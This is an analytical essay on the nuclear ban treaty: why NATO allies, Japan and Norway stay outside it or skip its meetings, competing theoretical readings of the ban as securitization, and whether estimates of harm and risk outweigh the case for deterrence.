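NATO's 1949 founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. Members' obligation to support nuclear deterrence comes from policies they have all agreed since, including their 2010 declaration that NATO will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. PAX argues that NATO could therefore adopt a non-nuclear policy and continue as an alliance. That seems legally correct, but politically it would require the agreement of the United States, Britain and France, so it offers little help to a single ally that wants to join the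 ban and stay on good terms with the rest.

Countries that cooperate with NATO without being members have had more freedom to join the ban. Austria, Ireland, Kazakhstan and Malta did so while belonging to NATO's partnership programme. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, and a government inquiry reported on the consequences of joining in 2019. Sweden did not sign, and it became a NATO member in 2024.

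### Japan

Japan is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack in war, and survivors of the attacks were among the treaty's most effective advocates, but its government has consistently refused to join. Japan relies on the United States to deter three nuclear-armed neighbours, China, Russia and North Korea. Hirofumi Tosaki, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, explained in 2017 that the government saw the ban as destabilising and of no help with the threats in its region.

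Japan has tried to support the humanitarian message without accepting a legal ban. It joined the joint statement of October 2013 only after the drafters had changed the text to fit its security policy, according to the government's explanation, published by Pressenza. In 2024 Nihon Hidankyo, the main organisation of atomic bomb survivors, won the Nobel Peace Prize. The government came under strong pressure at home to observe the ban treaty's next meeting, in March 2025, but did not attend. At the NPT conference in 2026 Japan's representative again recalled Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and spoke about a statement on disarmament education that 116 states had supported.

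Many survivors find this position painful, but a government can consistently believe that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons again and that American weapons make their use against Japan less likely. It is harder to explain why Japan could not send an observer, who would have listened and spoken without committing Japan to any of the treaty's obligations.

### Norway and the empty observer seats

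In 2021 Hill advised NATO to keep opposing the ban but put more effort into disarmament, so that its opposition to one treaty did not obscure its support for disarmament in general. Some allies softened their approach for a while. Belgium, Germany and Norway observed the treaty's first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023. Norway stressed in 2023 that attending was not a step towards joining and that it fully supported NATO's nuclear deterrence.

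All three stayed away from the third meeting, in March 2025. *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that a NATO diplomat told a Hiroshima newspaper that the members had consulted and decided to skip it. Albania was the only member to attend, and it left after the first day. President Macron raised the idea of extending France's deterrent while the meeting was going on.

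Espen Barth Eide, Norway's foreign minister at the time, had hosted the Oslo conference twelve years earlier. *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026) reports that he explained the 2025 decision to stay away by citing the heightened threat and the need for unity in NATO. In October 2026 he told parliament that it was still valuable to attend when governments discuss disarmament, and that the previous year's absence did not settle whether Norway would attend later meetings.

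On 25 November he said the government had not yet decided whether to send a delegation to the treaty's first review conference. He argued that NATO must keep a credible nuclear deterrent as long as Russia has nuclear weapons, and pointed to the threats Russia had made during its war against Ukraine. Five days later the conference opened in New York without a Norwegian delegation. The coordinator of ICAN in Norway called the absence embarrassing.

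Eide's two positions do not strictly contradict each other. In 2013 he concluded that nobody could deal adequately with the aftermath of a nuclear explosion, which gives a government good reason to prevent one, and he now thinks NATO's weapons help prevent one. But Norway had already shown that it could attend a meeting as an observer and defend deterrence there, so its absence was mainly a message to its allies and Moscow. As a result, Norwegian diplomats missed a discussion of how to help the victims of nuclear weapons, a subject Norway had done much to put on the agenda.

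## Is the ban a rival security claim or an attempt to leave security language behind?

Governments that refuse to join the ban treaty nearly always cite security. The treaty's supporters talk about security too, but they talk just as much about burns, fallout, law and fairness. Scholars who sympathise with them disagree about whether the ban is a rival security claim or a move away from security language. The answer affects what campaigners should ask for next and how to tell whether they have succeeded.

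### Four readings

Some of the ban's supporters make a rival security claim. Kmentt argues that bystanders have their own security interest and that other states' deterrence endangers it. In the theory's terms, this is counter-securitization on behalf of humanity.

The ban also looks like desecuritization. Governments had long treated nuclear weapons as a special case, largely exempt from the usual legal questions about weapons, such as whether they can spare civilians. The coalition asked those questions about nuclear weapons and classed them with landmines and poison gas. Its treaty names no enemy, and much of the work under it, such as treating survivors and cleaning up test sites, is a job for health and environment ministries.

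Nick Ritchie, who wrote *The Diplomacy of Resistance* with Egeland, sees the ban as resistance to a hegemonic order, in which the preferences of the strongest states are treated as common sense. In his reading, the coalition objects both to the weapons and to an arrangement that lets a few governments own them and decide what counts as realistic.

The political scientist Olaf Corry offers another possibility with his distinction between securitization and "riskification", which he developed for climate politics. A securitizing actor points to a direct cause of harm, usually an enemy, and asks for defence against it. Riskification concerns the conditions that make harm possible, and the response is long-term precaution and better management, with no enemy to defeat. The Austrian chair's reasoning in 2014, that a small chance of an explosion adds up over the years, fits riskification well.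 In a note, Lewis-Jones suggests that efforts to devalue nuclear weapons may be riskification, which might explain why they have not forced anyone to disarm. But people who manage a risk usually accept reducing it, while the ban's supporters insist on eliminating it.

A diplomat could hold all four views at once. They compete mainly as explanations of the coalition's actions and as advice about what it should do.

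### Ritchie's two nuclear worlds

Ritchie (2022) makes the fullest case for resistance in *A contestation of nuclear ontologies*. He starts from the political theorist Robert Cox's account of hegemony as a fit between material power, ideas and institutions. In the nuclear case, these are the arsenals, the belief in deterrence, and institutions such as the NPT and the Security Council. As long as they support one another, the arrangement looks like a fact about the world, and hardly anyone notices that governments chose it. Opponents without military power have to work on the ideas and institutions. Cox, following the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, called this a "war of position", a slow effort to build the foundations of a different politics. Ritchie regards the ban treaty as one of those foundations.

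He then sorts what people say about nuclear weapons by whether they accept the weapons and whether they speak from a dominant or a subordinate position:

- The five nuclear-weapon states and the Western alliance describe a world of predatory states in which nuclear weapons are a permanent necessity. Ritchie calls this hegemonic nuclearism.
- India rejects the division between legitimate and illegitimate nuclear powers, but its answer was to build the bomb and treat it as a sign of national greatness. This is subaltern nuclearism, "subaltern" being Gramsci's word for people in a subordinate position.
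- Many Western think tanks and foundations want fewer weapons, but they work closely with the nuclear-armed governments, expect progress in small steps and worry most about "rogue states". This is hegemonic anti-nuclearism.
- The ban's supporters reject both the weapons and the order built around them, which Ritchie calls subaltern anti-nuclearism.

Ritchie thinks disarmament politics has become mainly a contest between hegemonic nuclearism and subaltern anti-nuclearism, and that the two are broadly incommensurable, meaning they share no standard for settling their dispute. A NATO planner starts by asking how to restrain hostile states, while a campaigner starts by asking who agreed to put people under threat of nuclear attack, so evidence that impresses one may seem irrelevant to the other.

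This would explain why attempts to find a middle ground have achieved so little. Japan, for instance, set up a group of experts in 2017 to build bridges between the two camps. Ritchie argues that bridge-builders tend to deny how deep the conflict is and so stifle the debate they hope to help. He prefers the philosopher Chantal Mouffe's idea of agonistic politics, in which opponents accept each other as legitimate but do not expect to agree.

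He draws on statements and working papers from disarmament meetings since 2010, which he sorted with text-analysis software, and on his own experience. He worked with UNIDIR in support of the humanitarian initiative from 2013 to 2018 and attended both the Vienna conference and the last round of treaty negotiations. The United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that he was also a panellist at the treaty members' meeting in March 2025. He therefore knows the coalition very well and has a stake in it. Public statements are good evidence of what governments want others to hear, but weaker evidence that the two sides cannot understand each other, because diplomats seldom concede a point in public.

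Several governments do not fit the division. Kazakhstan is a party to the ban treaty and a member of a military alliance led by Russia. Four states signed both rival humanitarian statements in 2015. Sweden voted for the treaty, then joined NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A government that changes course when its neighbourhood becomes more dangerous seems to be weighing the same considerations as before and reaching a different conclusion. Ritchie accepts that his categories overlap and that rival views exist inside each country, which makes "incommensurable" rather a strong word for the difference.

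His account of India also shows the limits of resistance as an explanation. Resentment of nuclear inequality can make a country want either abolition or its own nuclear weapons. Explaining why the coalition chose abolition also requires the humanitarian evidence or the security argument.

### Lewis-Jones: devaluing the weapons is not enough

Lewis-Jones also wants to end deterrence, but he thinks many disarmament advocates are going about it the wrong way. He starts from the premise that a government that relies on deterrence has already made a successful security claim, and renews it whenever relations with its rival get worse. He then asks what kind of challenge could defeat that claim.

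The usual answer is to devalue the weapons, so that owning them brings less prestige and seems less legitimate. He calls this a desecuritization of deterrence. Here he uses a scheme by Lene Hansen, a Danish scholar, who described four ways in which an issue can stop being a security matter:

- Under stabilization, the conflict cools down but could return.
- Under replacement, another security concern takes its place.
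- Under rearticulation, people move the issue into politics and try to resolve it there.
- Under silencing, the issue drops out of public debate.

Devaluing nuclear weapons is an example of rearticulation. Lewis-Jones objects that it has no timetable and that governments can reverse it in the next crisis, as he thinks NATO and Russia have been doing. He also quotes Ritchie, who favours devaluing, as having earlier conceded that nuclear weapons could lose much of their value and still seem legitimate in an extreme emergency. Devaluing would then fail when people most needed it, because a leader would be most tempted to use the weapons in such an emergency.

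Lewis-Jones therefore wants a securitization of humanity to "overwhelm" the claim for deterrence and put a new nuclear order in its place. He supports this with a distinction from psychology between symbolic threats, which attack what a group stands for, and physical threats to its existence. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people but did not threaten the survival of the American population, whereas a large nuclear war would threaten the survival of many populations at once. He thinks governments confuse the two kinds of threat when they justify deterrence. He follows Floyd's later argument that emergency measures against a real threat are sometimes a duty, and concludes that protecting humanity from nuclear war may be morally mandatory.

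Someone has to act on such a claim, but no existing body can enforce disarmament on the great powers. Lewis-Jones therefore suggests a supranational authority that would take control of all thermonuclear weapons. He thinks the Security Council is the only plausible candidate at present, and compares the idea to the Baruch Plan of 1946. If it worked, rival powers might also stop seeing each other as mortal enemies, because they could no longer destroy each other.

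He acknowledges that such an authority would at first look like a hegemonic power with a monopoly of force, and that most people would probably dislike it. He also accepts that a failed attempt at disarmament could be very destabilising and that any mistake would affect the whole world. His abstract calls the chances of success "marginal".

That last admission is damaging, because he also says that an attempt to securitize humanity must have a decent chance of success. The distinction between symbolic and physical threats is shaky too. When the Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, most Estonians survived but their state disappeared for half a century, so an Estonian government that fears Russia is worried about more than symbols. But Lewis-Jones is right that the ban has a real weakness, since a treaty can make nuclear weapons less respectable for decades without making a crisis any less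 dangerous.

### Who could act for humanity?

The Security Council is an awkward choice of guardian. Its five permanent members own most of the world's nuclear weapons, and each could veto any plan to take them away. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would have to hand theirs to a body dominated by rivals or countries they distrust. The bystanders in Kmentt's argument would still live with an arsenal they did not control, and accidents could still happen. They would be safer from a war between great powers, but would have no one to turn to if the Council became a tyrant.

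Other candidates have the opposite problem. The General Assembly can claim to speak for most governments, but it has no means of enforcement. Scientists and survivors have moral authority but no votes. Lewis-Jones mentions Mexico as a state that already acts for the survival of humanity. Mexico led the effort to make Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but it did so through an ordinary treaty among willing neighbours in 1967, which counts somewhat against his argument.

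Emergency powers would be another difficulty. To check that nobody had hidden ten bombs, inspectors would need to enter any military site in any country at short notice, and someone would have to use force if a government refused. Past emergencies over weapons of mass destruction have mostly given powerful states more freedom to act against weaker ones, as in Iraq in 2003. In a 2004 resolution, the Security Council ordered every country to pass laws keeping such weapons away from terrorists, but it created no new duty for the permanent members to disarm. Several governments complained that the Council was legislating for the whole world.

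States without nuclear weapons have good reasons to treat these weapons as a legal matter rather than an emergency. Jamaica's vote counts as much as anyone's in a treaty conference, whereas countries with strong armies and intelligence services usually make the decisions in an emergency. Laws also stay in force when public attention moves on, as it did from nuclear weapons after the Cold War. And fear of nuclear war does not reliably turn people against deterrence, since a frightened public may want to rely more on its own country's arsenal for protection.

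Lewis-Jones would answer that the law is too slow and that a nuclear war could come first. That may be true, but a world authority has no timetable either, and the states that would have to create it are the ones that refuse to join the treaty.

### What the treaty's members have written

The treaty's preamble, the members' consultations on security and the declaration of December 2026 show how the coalition collectively describes the danger. The negotiators wrote in the preamble that the risks from nuclear weapons, including those from accident and miscalculation, "concern the security of all humanity". They also wrote several paragraphs on humanitarian law and one on the suffering of survivors.

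In late 2023 the treaty's members began consultations, coordinated by Austria, on their own security concerns. They wanted to explain how nuclear weapons threaten states that do not have them, and to set the evidence of harm and risk against the assumptions behind deterrence. Austria reported to the March 2025 meeting. The United Nations draft report lists the consultations near the end of a long agenda item, after scientific advice and the treaty's gender provisions. However, delegates also held a separate debate on the risks of nuclear conflict to humanity.

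The treaty's members used their sharpest wording in the declaration that closed its first review conference. They called nuclear weapons "an acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state" and rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026). *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (洞口, 2026), an article in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, adds that they described the danger to humanity as existential and said deterrence threatens everyone's survival.

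| Text | Who needs protection | Threat | What members ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, 2017 | All humanity, including future generations | The existence of nuclear weapons, and any use of them | Complete elimination and respect for humanitarian law |
| Consultations, 2025 | The treaty's members and other states | Nuclear weapons and reliance on deterrence | A security debate that takes account of harm and risk |
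| Declaration, December 2026 | Humanity and "every state" | Nuclear weapons and the "fallacy" of deterrence | New members, human control over nuclear decisions, help for victims |

The descriptions of the threat have changed the most. In the preamble, the negotiators expressed concern about the slow pace of disarmament and the reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine. By 2026 the members were treating the doctrine itself as a danger to survival. "Every state" includes the nuclear-armed ones, so the members were telling the United States and Russia that their own arsenals make them less safe.

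Other speakers at the conference argued similarly. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening session in a video message that nuclear weapons "do not make us safer" (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). Members of several parliaments issued a statement rejecting the idea that nuclear weapons are a sustainable and responsible security strategy (洞口, *「核抑止論を断固拒否」*, 2026). Both statements appeal to security, so the speakers were probably not trying to leave security language behind.

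The measures they asked for are much more ordinary. Members called on other states to join the treaty as soon as possible, and set up a committee to work on a trust fund for victims and contaminated land. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they agreed on a mechanism to help victims but left its long-term financing unresolved. They scheduled their next meeting for November 2028. Even the declaration's title, as given in the campaigner Akira Kawasaki's newsletter (川崎 (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*), mentions both an imminent nuclear threat and strengthening the treaty's implementation.

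In the declaration, the members also asked the nuclear-armed states to guarantee effective human control over nuclear decisions, so that no AI system ever decides to use the weapons. This request is closer to managing a risk than to eliminating it. Members could make it and still want abolition, but it only makes sense if they expect the arsenals to exist for some time.

The ban is therefore best described as a rival security claim that its supporters pursue through ordinary law. By the strict definition it is only half a securitization, because the members say that survival is at stake but do not ask for exceptional measures. Giving up an entire arsenal would certainly be exceptional for a nuclear-armed government, but Article VI of the NPT has pointed towards disarmament since 1970, so the members are asking for an old promise to be kept.

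### Why claims for humanity rarely win

Lewis-Jones quotes Buzan and Wæver's observation that security claims for the whole world have rarely been able to compete with claims for states and blocs. Part of the reason is that an American president answers to American voters and a Russian president to a Russian elite, and neither answers to humanity. A claim for a nation can also point to an enemy, while humanity has none unless its own governments count as one. A hostile army frightens people more easily than the possibility that a system that has worked so far will fail.

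Claims on behalf of a large group can also lose support when members put other concerns first. Buzan and Wæver's example is the Sino-Soviet split, when China stopped accepting that the struggle between East and West came before its own concerns. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when Norway, which had helped launch the humanitarian conferences, put NATO unity first.

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Ye. I. Uchaev and A. A. Kvartalnov of MGIMO University in Moscow look instead at how people think about time. They argue that calling something an existential threat to humanity means saying that humanity's time may run out. Sovereign states, however, depend on the assumption that the future is open-ended. Governments make treaties without an end date, issue long-term debt and plan for later generations on that assumption. Someone who takes the end of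 humanity seriously therefore ends up questioning the system of states itself, which officials who work inside it are reluctant to do.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov say that policymakers respond by "eternalizing" the threat, coming to see nuclear weapons or climate change as something humanity can live with indefinitely. They find this response in the talks on international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

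The idea also fits some later events. In 1995 the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely, although its promise of disarmament was still unfulfilled. Even the ban's supporters seem to eternalize a little. They speak of threats to human survival, but their treaty has no end date and its members expect to meet again in two years.

But simpler explanations also account for both of their cases. Sears explained the failure of atomic control by the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. That rivalry was fading by 1992, but fossil fuels were cheap and the United States opposed firm targets, so governments agreed on a climate convention without binding cuts. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they later phased most of them out. They did this without giving up any assumptions about the future, probably because the problem was cheaper to solve.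 Attitudes to time may make claims on behalf of humanity harder to accept, but cost and rivalry seem to matter more.

### What would settle the question, and what depends on it

Texts alone cannot show why governments support the ban. Their responses to an offer from the nuclear-armed states would reveal more. No such offer is in sight, but suppose the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to keep only a few dozen warheads each, stored well away from their missiles, and refused to give up the last ones. Members who mainly want to manage a risk should welcome this as a great success. Those who object to the nuclear hierarchy would complain that the same five states still had their privilege. Supporters of the legal approach might be glad of the cuts but would still say that possession was wrong. Those most concerned with human survival would ask scientists whether a few dozen burning cities could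 still cause a global famine.

Once archives open, diplomatic records could also show whether delegates chose security language because they believed it or because they hoped it would persuade NATO governments. The case for desecuritization would be stronger if security language became rarer in the members' statements while legal and medical work grew, but since 2017 that language has become more common.

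What counts as progress depends on the reading. If the ban is mainly resistance, it has already achieved something by giving subordinate states an institution of their own, and compromise with NATO could weaken it. If it is about managing risk, then hotlines, longer warning times and taking missiles off alert are worthwhile in themselves. Some critics of deterrence reject that approach altogether. Lewis-Jones cites work by Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland on the "false promise" of nuclear risk reduction. They worry that modest safety measures make the arsenals look manageable and so help preserve them.

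If the ban is a security claim, as its members' statements increasingly suggest, its supporters need a security argument that can persuade Poland and South Korea as well as Austria. Humanitarian law can establish that using a nuclear weapon would be a crime, but it cannot show what will protect a frightened neighbour of Russia or North Korea once the weapons are gone.

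## Does evidence of harm and risk defeat the case for deterrence?

Any security argument for the ban has to answer defenders of deterrence, who have long held that no government starts a nuclear war because it would be terrible. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that the superpowers behaved cautiously because seeking too much increased the chance of total destruction. If he was right, every new study of burns, fallout or famine gives leaders another reason for caution, and the coalition's evidence strengthens deterrence.

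The coalition answers that a threat can fail, and that people should judge it by what happens when it does. Kmentt asks how much damage to food supplies, public health and the economy it would take to change the case for deterrence, and who has to find that damage acceptable. Jervis accepted that war could start through accident, loss of control or irrationality. The two sides agree about the harm and that deterrence could fail, but disagree about how likely it is to fail and how many other wars it prevents.

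These two questions are hard to answer separately. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader can more credibly threaten to let a crisis become so dangerous that it might get out of hand. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and the blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) describes the possible loss of control as part of how deterrence is meant to work. If so, a government that removed all the danger from its arsenal would also remove some of the deterrence.

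### How a small yearly risk adds up

The Austrian chair warned in 2014 that the risk of nuclear use accumulates. If the yearly chance of nuclear war stays constant, a 0.1% chance becomes about 10% over a century, and a 1% chance becomes about 63%. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* similarly puts the chance by 2100 at about 1 in 33 if the yearly chance is 0.04%, and at near certainty if it is 5%.

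In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Matthew Rendall (2022) argues that nuclear war is almost certain in the long run unless something important changes. He compares it to a pandemic, which experts can foresee without knowing when it will come.

If the yearly chance of nuclear war started at 1% and then fell by a twentieth of its value every year, the total chance over all future time would be only about 18%. The risk is also unlikely to be constant from year to year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe a government as having an inclination to use its weapons and a threshold that this inclination must cross, both of which change with leaders, crises and technology. But when the yearly chances are small, the total depends almost entirely on their average, so a few very dangerous years and many quiet ones give about the same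 total as a steady risk with the same average.

A more serious problem with resting the case on inevitability is that the risk of the wars deterrence prevents also accumulates. If deterrence removes a 1% yearly chance of a conventional third world war, there is a 63% chance that it will prevent at least one such war in a century. Over a long enough period, nuclear war with deterrence and conventional world war without it both become nearly certain, so one also has to compare how bad they would be.

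### The break-even sum

The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed a way to do this in 2019. As Phillips (2020) explains in *Article Review 138*, Kydd thought that optimists about nuclear weapons focus on how often wars happen, while pessimists focus on how bad they are. He multiplied frequency by severity to get the expected harm from war.

A simple version counts expected deaths. Suppose deterrence prevents a 1% yearly chance of a war that would kill 50 million people. It then saves an expected 500,000 lives a year. That number must be weighed against the yearly chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the number of people it would kill. All the figures below are illustrative.

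| Deaths in the nuclear war | Yearly chance that cancels the benefit | Equivalent to one war every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5% | 200 years |
| 500 million | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 2 billion | 0.025% | 4,000 years |
| 5 billion | 0.01% | 10,000 years |

The inputs for conventional war have some basis in history. Great-power wars have averaged about two a century in modern times, according to Rendall, and the Second World War killed more than 50 million people. A defender of deterrence could reasonably argue for using a higher death toll, since that war killed roughly 3% of humanity and the same share today would be about 250 million people. This would make the benefit of deterrence five times as large. A critic could reply that deterrence probably prevents only some of these wars.

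The famine estimates can reverse the answer even if the chance of war stays the same. In Xia and colleagues' scenario of a war between the United States and Russia, the explosions kill 360 million people. At a yearly chance of 0.1%, that is 360,000 expected deaths a year, which is still less than the benefit of deterrence. Adding the 5.3 billion people left without food raises the figure to about 5.7 million a year, eleven times the benefit. So two officials who agree about Russia and about the reliability of warning systems could still disagree about deterrence because one of them doubts the soot figures. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain, and says that nuclear winter could kill more people than blast, radiation and fallout.

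Counting expected deaths also leaves out freedom and future generations. Some defenders of deterrence care about freedom from conquest as well as survival. Rendall answers that if the Soviet Union had overrun the United States, communist rule might have lasted a few decades, while the damage from a large nuclear war could be permanent. Lewis-Jones thinks such a war could end advanced civilisation for good and so prevent billions or even trillions of future lives, in which case hardly any benefit could justify the risk. But Scouras considers it careless to call nuclear war an existential risk.

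The comparison leaves out drawbacks on both sides. Even with nuclear deterrence, NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums preparing for a conventional war, according to *Conflicts that leave something to chance*. Abolition would not reduce the chance of nuclear war to zero either, since disarmed rivals could rearm. The coalition has to count that risk against abolition, but it rarely does.

### Estimates of the yearly chance

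Nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war directly, so most published figures come from asking people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of specialists. It asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. It also collected earlier survey results. The table gives medians, and the yearly figures assume a constant risk.

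| Survey | Who answered | Event | Chance | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
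| 2024 | 110 experts | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | about 0.25% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 1% | about 0.05% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differ, and one bomb exploding is much more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. But even people answering the same question in 2024 differed by a factor of five, and a sample of the American public put the probability at 10%, twice the experts' figure.

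At the experts' forecast rate, deterrence causes more deaths than it prevents if the average catastrophe kills over 200 million people. At the superforecasters' rate, the average would have to exceed a billion. In the smallest India-Pakistan war that Xia and colleagues modelled, about 280 million people die in the explosions or go without food, which is above the experts' break-even point but below the superforecasters'. The forecasts also cover catastrophes that kill as few as 10 million people, which would lower the average.

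However, the forecasts are not independent evidence about deterrence. Participants who gave low figures often pointed to deterrence's long record of success, while worried participants mentioned current wars, new weapons technology and the weakening of arms control. A low forecast may therefore already be based on the assumption that deterrence works, which is what its defenders are trying to prove. Most participants were in the United States, Western Europe or South Asia, with very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The surveys in the table are also all about nuclear disaster. Judging deterrence also requires an estimate of how likely a great-power war would be if nobody had nuclear weapons, and none of the surveys includes one.

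Forecasts about particular crises vary too. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe by 2045, to about 10%. Lewis-Jones describes an American wargame of a war over Taiwan that ended in a strategic nuclear exchange in 3 of 15 rounds (20%). That result is worrying, but it is not a forecast, because wargamers explore how escalation might happen and their players have nothing to lose. Open Nuclear Network's *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) puts the baseline chance of nuclear conflict between the two countries at 1.3% through 2030.

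Leaders do reason with such numbers. In October 2022 American officials worried that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, later acknowledged that Washington was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly because of this fear. He said that nothing was more serious, even if the chance rose only "from 5 to 15 per cent". A defender of deterrence can say that nuclear weapons helped to prevent a war between NATO and Russia. But they also protected a country that had invaded its neighbour, and an assessment of deterrence should count the people killed in that invasion.

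### Is the long peace a trend or luck?

Defenders of deterrence rely most heavily on the absence of a war between great powers since 1945. If such wars had continued to break out at random at the old rate of two a century, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without one would be about 20%, which is too high to rule out luck. Rendall cites the political scientist Bear Braumoeller for the view that the long peace could be random chance, and the statistician Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace would have to last at least another century to stand out clearly from the earlier pattern. The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the opposite view, that the decline in war is real. It is also debatable whether the great powers have avoided war since 1945, because Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953.

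The US Department of Defense has used a different statistic. Its 2018 review of nuclear policy included a chart in which deaths in war, as a share of world population, fall sharply after 1945. In *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era*, Ice, Scouras and Toton (2022) traced the chart back to a sketch from the 1990s, and tried and failed to recreate both versions from the original data.

They also found a basic error in the design of the charts, which used 100-year blocks for the 17th, 18th and 19th centuries and much shorter blocks for the 20th. Longer blocks contain more wars, so the earlier centuries looked bloodier than they were. When Ice and her colleagues corrected this, they found that death rates after 1945 were similar to those in many earlier periods, though still far below those of the world wars.

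This removes a bad argument for deterrence but doesn't show that deterrence failed. Ice and colleagues acknowledge that death counts cannot show how many people would have died in a world without nuclear weapons. Total deaths also include civil wars and wars between small states, which nuclear deterrence was never supposed to stop.

Some scholars think a third world war was unlikely even without nuclear weapons, because the memory of the second was fresh, both superpowers were fairly content with what they had, and any war between them could have escalated to a similar scale. The evidence for deterrence is better in particular crises. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war, which helped them settle the Cuban missile crisis. But the crisis was about nuclear missiles, so nuclear weapons had also helped cause it.

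The record since 1945 is also too short to give a precise estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war. If that chance had been 0.1%, the world would have had a 92% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 1% the chance would have been 44%, and at 5% only about 2%. So 5% looks too high, but there is no good way to tell 1% from 0.1%, and that difference could change the result of the break-even calculation. Rendall makes a similar point against Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman, who took the absence of nuclear war as a sign that deterrence is reliable.

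### Why near misses settle so little

Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers study occasions when one might have started. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, possibly the largest set available, and sorted the routes to war into 14 scenarios. They declined to calculate a probability of war because experts disagree so much about how close the incidents came to it. For example, Patricia Lewis and her colleagues identified several narrow escapes, but Tertrais found none.

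An incident from the Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it can be to judge how close a nuclear strike came. American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In others, Arkhipov only calmed him down, and the submarine never came close to firing. The first version suggests that one man's temperament prevented a nuclear strike, while in the second the officers behaved much as a navy would want.

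More incidents would not solve this. If each of 60 incidents had carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance of escaping all of them would be 55%. If each had carried a 5% chance, it would be about 5%. Surviving them all therefore sets only a loose upper limit on the risk, as counting peaceful years does. Airlines can learn much more from near misses because crashes sometimes happen, and investigators know what usually separates a near miss from a crash.

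Rendall uses flying to make a different point, which is that a safe landing depends heavily on the pilot's skill but also partly on luck, so even an airline with excellent pilots can't expect never to have a crash. Success can even make people careless. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, a run of successful flights had made NASA officials more relaxed about small flaws in its design.

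Recent events are just as ambiguous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) counts three conflicts in 2025 that risked nuclear escalation. India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes that May and stopped after four days. One can take this as proof that nuclear weapons keep wars short or that they do not prevent wars from starting.

The median participant in Williams and colleagues' survey said that an accidental nuclear detonation would not change their forecast of a catastrophe. Participants thought most of the danger came from conflicts between hostile states. If they are right, the humanitarian campaign's stories about false alarms matter mainly because a false alarm could happen during a crisis, when officials are more likely to believe it.

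### Why each generation keeps the weapons

Even if the coalition is right that deterrence is a bad bet for humanity, it could still be a good bet for the people who make the decision. Rendall develops this argument in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026), which builds on Sears's work.

His account starts in the 1940s, when leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy. Harry Truman was only half persuaded that it was needed, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people saw how dangerous the bomb was, governments had built armed forces and alliances around it, which made it hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control early on, before people understand why they should control it.

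The weapons then stayed because the nuclear-armed states enjoy the benefits of deterrence immediately, in status and in what they believe is a lower risk of war, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and on people not yet born. Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", borrowing a term that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied to fossil fuels.

At the experts' rate of 0.25% a year, an American president who serves eight years has about a 2% chance of seeing a nuclear catastrophe in office. If the rate never changes, each later president who serves eight years faces the same odds, and there is an 88% chance that no catastrophe happens in the next 50 years. Disarmament, by contrast, would cause difficulties at once, including frightened allies and a possible loss of votes. Even modest improvements are hard to get adopted when other business is more urgent. Williams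 and colleagues' experts thought that a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, but gave it only a 15% chance of adoption.

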